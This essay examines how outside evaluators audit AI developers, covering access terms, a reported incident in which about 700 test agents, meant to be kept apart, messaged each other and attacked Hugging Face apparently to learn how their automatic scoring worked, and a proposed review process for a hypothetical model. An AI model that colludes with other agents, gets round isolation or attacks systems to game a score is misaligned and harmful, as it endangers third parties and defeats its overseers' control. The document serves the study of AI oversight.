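AI companies have only recently started to let outsiders see the kind of evidence that financial auditors routinely see. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but says it can't publish all the relevant material because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outside evaluators can examine that material and report their conclusions. Anthropic thinks they should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

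Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still require redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms, described in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which allowed Anthropic to block their review altogether. Anthropic didn't block or redact any of it. But the review was short, and they based it only on the company's internal version of its August report.

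METR's new access allowed a much deeper study, but METR could show readers much less of the evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

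British MPs asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, summarised METR's main finding. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with the findings but couldn't give the MPs the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

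QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the evidence. METR has done far better by reading the evidence, but it can't show most of it, so an MP who reads METR's conclusions has to rely largely on its reputation to know that it did.

The deeper study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also came late, on the same day in November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A second opinion on a threshold is most useful while the company is still deciding how to respond, and this one came almost four months after that date.

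METR had examined another Anthropic model sooner, but in less depth. In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5. Its staff used the model through the same kind of connection as a software developer, and Anthropic gave them a little extra information. The model did too well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks for the staff to find the upper limit of its abilities. They still thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its progress seemed in line with earlier trends. This review could have influenced the release, but its evidence was thin compared with that of the later review, which came too late to do so. An outside reviewer with permanent access might eventually be able to gather good evidence before a release.

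### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that the company would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's November agreements with four organisations but concluded that they fall short of that promise. Transluce, one of the four, says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

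Three of them will assess the company's models or tests and report to the public. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers.

| Assessor | Subject | Who sets the scope | What OpenAI can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | METR sets its own priorities within the run and the access both sides agreed on | Confidential information |
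| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | The pilot covers four agreed claims, such as that training didn't encourage this behaviour | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | The two agreed on the subject, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Non-public information and all results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |

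OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an audit.

Transluce negotiated some protection in case OpenAI would prefer not to hear bad news. It takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff who come on site. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

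That last term could matter more than anything Transluce publishes. Its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, and the results will go to the committee, which can delay a major release, but not to the public. The other assessors may also see evidence before a release decision, because they will examine training and models in internal use. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face.

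Even when assessors see the evidence early, no one has to wait for their opinion. A company can't use audited accounts to sell shares until the auditor has signed, but OpenAI's leadership still decides when a model is ready. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Unlike financial auditors, AI auditors also lack agreed rules to check a company against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Apollo Research proposes that developers state specific claims and ask evaluators to test them. This would make it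 easier to see when a claim has failed, but much would depend on which claims were chosen, and developers would have a strong incentive to offer the ones they expected to pass.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate after AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At the end of the month, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices for what they expected to be a two-day visit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

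They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Until then, people had believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

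No justification written before the test could have revealed any of this. A careful reviewer might have asked in June whether the agents were isolated, but she could only have estimated how they would behave if they weren't. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

They got most of this material only because OpenAI let them come back. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this evidence was, OpenAI invited them for a third visit and supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. They spent six days there in total and revised their report substantially after each return visit. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, mostly to read records that were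 too long for three people to read themselves. They found that these AI assistants were often unreliable and hard to check.

The investigation was narrow. Both sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI chose the dates to be covered, which left out similar behaviour during training in earlier months and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also had no mandate to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had conducted its own investigation or whether its planned fixes were adequate. They could therefore establish far more about the agents than about the people who had decided to run them that way.

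The investigators were unusually frank about another limit, which is that METR depends on companies to let it in. They knew that an unwelcome report could discourage other companies from inviting anyone to investigate after a serious incident. They admit that this influenced some of their choices about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. The experiments with known audiences showed a similar problem, though here it was the reviewer who had to consider what the audience wanted. A government inspector doesn't need an invitation, and so has less reason to worry about this.

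### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, partly informed by the outside investigation. OpenAI had reviewed Wijk and colleagues' report before publication and could redact it. They didn't see OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their agreed scope. OpenAI had already taken the main model involved out of use, and it now promised to improve its training, supervision, computing infrastructure and response to incidents. Cotra notes that it also reported slowing down some training to make it safer.

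In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, called these good practical steps but was disappointed by how little OpenAI had reflected on its decisions and safety culture. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed out what the company still hadn't disclosed.

This pattern is roughly what research on accountability would predict. A company can correct a fault in its software without admitting that anyone judged badly, so technical lessons are the easiest to publish. The outside investigators might have asked harder questions about the decisions, but the decisions were outside their scope. As a result, neither of the two reports, which were published on the same day, looked closely at why people at OpenAI had thought the test was safe to run.

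### California's lawsuit

A court may now look into that. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court hasn't decided whether that is true.

A lawsuit can go further than METR's investigation in assigning responsibility, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. The company doesn't choose the questions or the dates. But hindsight distorts judgments about what was foreseeable. After 700 agents have attacked another company, it is hard to imagine how the risk looked to someone planning a routine test. Notes written before the test would help the court more than anyone's memory of it, because they would show which dangers OpenAI's staff had considered and why they had accepted them.

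The prospect of such a case could also deter carelessness at other companies. Deterrence only works on people who think about a later review while they are still deciding, so an effective threat of inspection is a kind of pre-decisional accountability. It may not help, though, because managers who feel threatened are prone to escalation of commitment. A company that expects to end up in court may also tell its staff to write less down, or decide that inviting METR would give the other side evidence.

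Companies can reduce these risks by sharing incidents that caused no harm, as airlines do, because less is at stake in them. The break-in at Hugging Face was too serious to handle this way. If the state had ignored it, other developers would have learned that such incidents lead to nothing worse than embarrassment.

### Three dismissals

Any outside review depends on what employees are willing to tell the reviewer. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had worked on the safety case for a hypothetical AI agent that might leak sensitive information.

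According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

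Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the messages and the investigation aren't public. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and permission to talk to an evaluator doesn't allow an employee to share everything. The company may also have enforced a real rule against people whose views it found inconvenient.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on the answer. An employee who can't tell what is allowed will probably be more cautious than she needs to be. She might answer an assessor's questions accurately but not mention a strange result that nobody asked about. This would weaken a review before a release as much as one afterwards, and the assessor might never find out, since there would be no redaction to disclose.

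OpenAI's terms for its new assessors may add to the caution. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company against gossip and misunderstandings, and Apollo can still use a conversation to work out where to look. But an employee who raises a concern knows that Apollo may ask OpenAI to confirm it, and that OpenAI may then wonder who mentioned it. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

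Wijk and colleagues had a better experience when they visited in July and August. They spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming. Those conversations took place before the dismissals and were about how AI agents had behaved. Employees may find it harder to be open about a decision their own managers made.

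## How red-teamers, auditors and deployment reviewers could be asked to justify a sign-off

No experiment seems to have tested how accountability affects the people who approve AI models, so a company that wants to use the research has to adapt findings about students, doctors and accountants. The table shows one way to do this. "Tested" means researchers have tried the step on people doing other work, "inferred" means the step follows from research on something similar, and "untested" means neither is true.

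| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tell people before they see any results that they will have to explain their judgment | Tested, mostly on students |
| Decide in advance which results would block the release | Inferred from scientific journals that accept studies before anyone has collected the data |
| Record each person's private judgment before any discussion | Inferred from auditors who leaned towards a partner's view once they knew it |
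| Write the strongest case against release before making a recommendation | Tested on other kinds of plan |
| Answer to a reader whose view nobody knows, picked by lot | Tested for the unknown view, untested for the lottery |
| Give written reasons for overriding a concern | Inferred from doctors who had to justify antibiotics |
| Reopen the decision after certain events, under someone who didn't sign it | Untested |

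Nobody has tested the seven steps together either. An invented release can at least show how they would fit.

Suppose a company plans to launch Heron, a model that writes and runs code, in six weeks. Unlike the company's earlier models, Heron can use the internet, and the product team wants customers to have open internet access from the first day. The main danger is that Heron will break into other people's computers, either because a customer tells it to or because it takes a shortcut nobody intended.

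### Before the tests begin

Red-teamers, auditors and deployment reviewers could be told before they see any test results that they will have to justify a sign-off, because telling people later worked less well in Tetlock and Kim's study.

The wording of the request may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast a demand to "justify/defend your views" with a request to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They think such small changes can have large effects, but say researchers haven't fully investigated them. Heron's notice might read: "Before the release decision, a colleague will ask how you reached your view. We'd like to know what you checked, what you couldn't check and what would change your mind."

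The company also decides which results would block the release. Without such limits, as Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself, if the release matters enough to it. Two limits for Heron might be:

- If Heron breaks into any of ten test networks without human help, customers won't get open internet access.
- If the red team has less than two weeks with the version that customers will use, the release will wait.

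Scientists have tried something similar with registered reports. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish it before the researchers collect any data. If they follow the plan, the journal publishes the paper whatever the results. They can make only minor changes to the plan, with an editor's approval. More than 300 journals now offer this format.

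*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that the format reduces false positives and the tendency to publish only positive results. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they are less sure about, which would explain part of the gap.

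The quality of the work doesn't seem to suffer. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as much more rigorous than comparable standard papers and just as creative.

A plan that nobody enforces achieves much less. Many scientists preregister their studies by filing a plan in advance, but no journal has to approve it. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 sports science articles. Results supported the hypothesis in 45% of the preregistered studies and 56% of the others, a difference too small to matter much in practice. For 93 of the 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, the original plan had a different hypothesis or none.

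Any change to Heron's limits therefore needs approval from someone outside the product team, in a role like a journal editor's. Even then, the company will be under more pressure than a scientist with a registered report, because it earns nothing from a model it can't release, while the scientist gets a publication whatever the result. The company can reduce the pressure on its staff by making sure that no red-teamer's or reviewer's bonus depends on the launch, but it will still have a financial interest in the result.

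### Private judgments and imagined failures

After two weeks of testing, Heron has made 50 attempts on the ten networks and failed every time. Before meeting, the red-teamer, the auditor and three deployment reviewers each write down whether they would give customers open internet access. They also estimate the chance that somebody will publicly show Heron breaking into a real system within 30 days of release.

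Four of them write between 2% and 5%. The red-teamer writes 30%, because in nine of the 50 attempts Heron was still making progress when the test's one-hour limit stopped it. If the head of the committee had spoken first, the red-teamer might have decided the nine attempts weren't worth mentioning. The chair reads out the five numbers without names, so that people can change their minds without retracting anything in public.

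The group then writes the case against release by imagining that Heron has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this a premortem. The leader announces that the project has ended in disaster, everyone silently writes down possible reasons, and they take turns reading out one each. Collins's *The premortem* retells Klein's example of a team building software to help the military plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then said the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this, but had been reluctant to mention it.

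People often overstate the evidence for premortems. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people listed about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. As Collins points out, the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein nevertheless described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, and organisations have repeated a version of his claim.

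Later experiments give better support. Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. The drop is useful only if they had been too confident to begin with.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) studied a task closer to a safety review. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Teams that held a premortem found more of these problems than teams that brainstormed in the usual way. A panel of experts also judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both creative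 and plausible.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports that people who imagined failing became less confident, but tended to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were also no more likely than other participants to act to improve their results. The four studies had 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. They were working alone on personal tasks, and a team might behave differently. But a safety committee asked to imagine a failure could easily blame hackers and careless customers without mentioning its own tests.

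Heron's committee therefore gets this instruction: "It is six months from now. Heron has broken into a hospital's network, and we have withdrawn it. Write down what happened and which of our own decisions made it possible." One reviewer writes that a customer left Heron running overnight. The red-teamer writes that nobody tested it for longer than an hour. Together, the two answers make a much stronger case against release than either would alone.

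A premortem needn't take long, which matters because the product team may object that all this will delay the launch. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a report by US Department of Energy contractors, reviews 39 premortems at a nuclear site. Each took about three hours and produced 32 risks on average. Of the 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers, 74% had come from the premortems. The 74% figure isn't a fair comparison with other methods, because the premortems took place first and could collect all the obvious risks.

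Some participants may still use a premortem to stall. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that people can drag out a plan "in a futile effort to minimize all risk", or water it down until it achieves little. They also worried about leaks, so they held theirs quietly, among people they trusted, and kept no written record. An AI company needs some written record, because someone who reopens the decision later will need to know what the committee feared. It could throw away the individual lists and keep one agreed page of objections. It could also limit the meeting to half a day, and let an objection delay the release only if somebody can say what evidence would answer it.

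### Different questions for different roles

A red-teamer, an auditor and a deployment reviewer know different things, but asking each of them whether Heron is "safe" would likely get the same vague answer.

| Person | Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer | What did you try, what did you leave out, and what does it mean that Heron never succeeded? | "Extensive testing found no serious problems." | "We made 50 attempts, each limited to an hour. Heron was still making progress in nine of them, so I don't know what it would do overnight." |
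| Auditor | Would the company's evidence convince someone who had no opinion about Heron? | "I agree that the risk is low." | "I think the risk is low, mostly because similar models have caused little trouble. The company's own tests are too short to show it." |
| Deployment reviewer | What would customers gain from open internet access, and why is that worth the remaining risk? | "The benefits outweigh the risks." | "Most customers only need Heron to read technical manuals, and a list of approved websites would allow that. I can't yet justify the extra risk of open access." |

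The red-teamer also has to explain what 50 failed attempts can show. If Heron had a 6% chance of success at each attempt, it would still fail 50 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Her tests are therefore evidence against a success rate well above 6%, but they can't rule out one of 2% or 3%. With thousands of customers, even a rate that low could soon lead to real break-ins. The calculation also assumes that customers will use Heron the way the testers did.

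Auditors mainly need to judge the conclusion and the evidence separately, as METR (2026) did when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this". If METR had said only whether it agreed, Anthropic would have had an endorsement and no reason to improve its survey.

In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR went further and graded each claim separately. It asked whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR believed the claim. For example, METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. Grades like these show a board which part of the argument needs more work. Heron's auditor could grade the claims about hacking, misuse and monitoring in the same way.

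Deployment reviewers have to weigh the red-teamer's and auditor's answers against what customers would gain. They should compare open access with the safest version that would still be useful, since almost any product looks worthwhile next to having no product.

### A reader picked by lot

One of the three deployment reviewers drafts a recommendation and then explains it in person to a reader from outside the project. She knows from the start that she will have to explain it, but the company draws the reader's name only after she has finished the draft, so she can't tailor the draft to that reader's opinions.

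Choosing the reader by lottery can't hide that management wants to launch Heron, and if all the possible readers own shares in the company, the reviewer can guess what most of them would like to hear. The pool should therefore include outside specialists who have signed confidentiality agreements, as well as staff whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. It helps if some of them are known to be impatient with excessive caution, because the reviewer could also guess what uniformly cautious readers would like to hear.

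The reader must also know enough to ask good questions. Beck quotes a warning from Tetlock's research that people who consider an audience illegitimate may assert their views "even more vigorously" or stop making an effort. A security engineer might do either if she had to justify her sign-off to a randomly chosen accountant.

One reader is probably enough for a reviewer's draft. Tetlock told Beck that answering to too many audiences can cause "analysis paralysis", and a reviewer who faces ten questioners may look for a recommendation that offends none of them. The reader should be able to send the draft back once with questions that the reviewer has to answer, but doesn't need a veto.

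### Reasons for overriding a concern

The deployment reviewers recommend releasing Heron with a list of approved websites while the red team repeats its tests with a 24-hour limit. The head of product asks the chief executive to allow open access immediately. Before agreeing, the chief executive has to write down the red-teamer's concern in words she accepts, the evidence that answers it, and what would show he was wrong.

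The chief executive writes that customers will have the same one-hour limit as the testers. The red-teamer replies that customers can let Heron run all night, and the chief executive accepts the restricted release. Another chief executive might have written "our competitors already offer this" and gone ahead, but the board would have known what he was relying on.

This rule could make reviewers too cautious if concerns are much quicker to raise than to answer. Tetlock and Mellers list indiscriminate risk aversion among the known effects of accountability. A company can guard against this caution by requiring reasons for blocking a release as well as for approving one, and by asking what customers would lose from a delay.

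A recent experiment suggests that people who have to give reasons whether they accept or reject something can become more selective without becoming more negative. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write a reason for each decision.

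| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% |

If writing had simply made the 129 students harder to please, they would have accepted fewer sound suggestions too. The small difference in how often sound suggestions were accepted could easily be due to chance.

However, many of the reasons were poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable" or "worth adding", and some wrote "Not really necessary" under every flawed suggestion they rejected. Of the students required to give reasons, 16% still accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 31% of those who wrote nothing. Tao and colleagues can't say exactly why the requirement worked, but it may have helped partly by slowing people down. The students submitted their answers anonymously, so they had less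 incentive to write well than someone who expects to discuss her answers with a reader.

These comments show how quickly a form can become a ritual, even for students who had filled it in only once. A reviewer on her twentieth release will also have old answers to copy. Heron's reader could check whether each answer would be equally true of last year's model, and send it back if so. The company could also change the questions from time to time and drop any that never produce a useful answer.

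### When AI writes the reasons

Reviewers can now get an AI model to produce specific, well-written reasons in seconds. Academic reviewers, who also have to justify their verdicts in writing, already do this on a large scale. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied a machine learning conference with more than 17,000 reviewers. The organisers banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the papers or draft reviews.

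In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted doing something the rules prohibited. The true figures may be higher, because software for detecting AI-written text classified only about half of the reviews under the ban as written by humans. However, such software can mistake a human review polished by an AI for one that an AI wrote. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits.

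The choice of rule barely affected the scores or which papers the conference accepted. This is mildly reassuring, but Kim and colleagues compared two rules that many people broke, and had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. Reviews under the looser rule were 5.5% to 7% longer, and in one of two comparisons the organisers' senior reviewers rated them slightly better. A board that judges a safety rationale by its length and polish could therefore reward the use of AI without learning whether the reviewer had thought about the model.

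Most reviewers who used AI said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, but some were less comfortable. One said they did not feel they fully owned the review, and another may have let the AI change the final judgment.

A company that banned AI from Heron's review would probably have the same trouble enforcing the ban. It can instead ask the reviewers to write their private judgments before they consult a model, and give the conversation with the reader more weight than the document. Someone who hasn't read the test transcripts will struggle to explain, without notes, why nine attempts ran out of time. The conversation is also closer to Tetlock and colleagues' 1989 study, in which participants expected to defend their opinions aloud.

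AI is more useful for finding objections. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four language models as reviewers of safety cases and concluded that they couldn't yet replace people. Newer models may do better, and even a mediocre one might flag that no test lasted longer than an hour. The committee should write its own list of objections first, then ask a model other than Heron what is missing. If the model writes the whole list, it may be longer, but the committee's members will lose the chance to change their own minds while writing it.

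### Reopening the decision

Heron's sign-off includes a list of events that will reopen it:

- Customers can run Heron for longer than the red team tested it.
- The company gives Heron a new tool or wider internet access.
- Monitoring shows Heron entering a system without permission.
- An outsider publishes a reliable way around its safeguards.

The auditor should see the list before the release, because insiders may leave out an event that seems unlikely to them. METR found such a gap in Anthropic's list for Claude Opus 4.6. It recommended adding the case where another major AI developer used a Claude model on a large scale, since Anthropic's argument assumed this wasn't happening.

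Eight weeks after the launch, the product team wants to double the time Heron can work without supervision, to 48 hours. This reopens the decision, and the company assigns it to a reviewer who didn't sign the original approval. People tend to persist with a failing project they chose, so the original reviewers might find it hard to admit that Heron had become more dangerous. The original reviewers still supply the facts, but the new reviewer makes the recommendation.

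She asks whether the company would release Heron today, with a 48-hour limit and everything it has learned since the launch. If she says no, the first decision may still have been reasonable, which should make it easier for her colleagues to help her. Too many triggers would be counterproductive, because people who have to reopen a decision every week will soon learn to close it again without examining it.

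### Why a clean record proves little

After a few years, the company will want to know which of its reviewers are good at their jobs. Counting disasters won't tell it. Suppose that a careful reviewer approves models with a 1% chance each of causing a serious incident, and a careless one approves models with a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that each of them gets through 20 releases without an incident is:

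- careful reviewer: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%
- careless reviewer: 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

The careless reviewer has caused three times the risk but will probably still have a perfect record. If the company started with no idea which kind of reviewer it had, 20 releases without an incident should make it only about 60% confident that its reviewer was the careful one. She would have to approve 99 models without an incident before a careless reviewer would have less than a 5% chance of doing as well. At four releases a year, this would take almost 25 years.

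An incident is also limited evidence that a reviewer is careless. The careful reviewer has an 18% chance of at least one incident over 20 releases, so a company that dismissed reviewers after their first incident would lose some of its best ones.

The company can learn more from events that are more common than disasters. Before each release, reviewers could estimate the chance that someone will publish a way around the safeguards within 30 days, that more than one session in 10,000 will set off a security alert, or that the company will have to tighten a restriction within three months. With ten such questions per release, the company would have 200 forecasts after 20 releases and could grade them with the Brier score from the forecasting tournament. Forecasts for the same release would tend to go wrong together, so they would provide less information than 200 unrelated ones, but still far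 more than a count of disasters.

Tetlock and Mellers describe several ways this kind of grading can go wrong. Reviewers can raise their scores by choosing easy questions, so someone else should choose the questions. Also, if a reviewer predicts that hackers will get past a safeguard and the company fixes it in time, her forecast will look too pessimistic even though the warning was good. The company should leave such questions out of her score, or ask her to forecast what will happen if nobody changes anything.

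Reviewers may also exaggerate a danger on purpose, because missing it would be much worse than a false alarm. They don't need to exaggerate if the company asks for the forecast and the recommendation separately. The red-teamer can then say that Heron has a 10% chance of breaking into a real system and still argue that 10% is too high.

A reviewer who predicts security alerts well won't necessarily be good at judging the chance of a catastrophe. But if she gives a 5% chance to events that happen a third of the time, the company has good reason to question her when she calls a catastrophe very unlikely.
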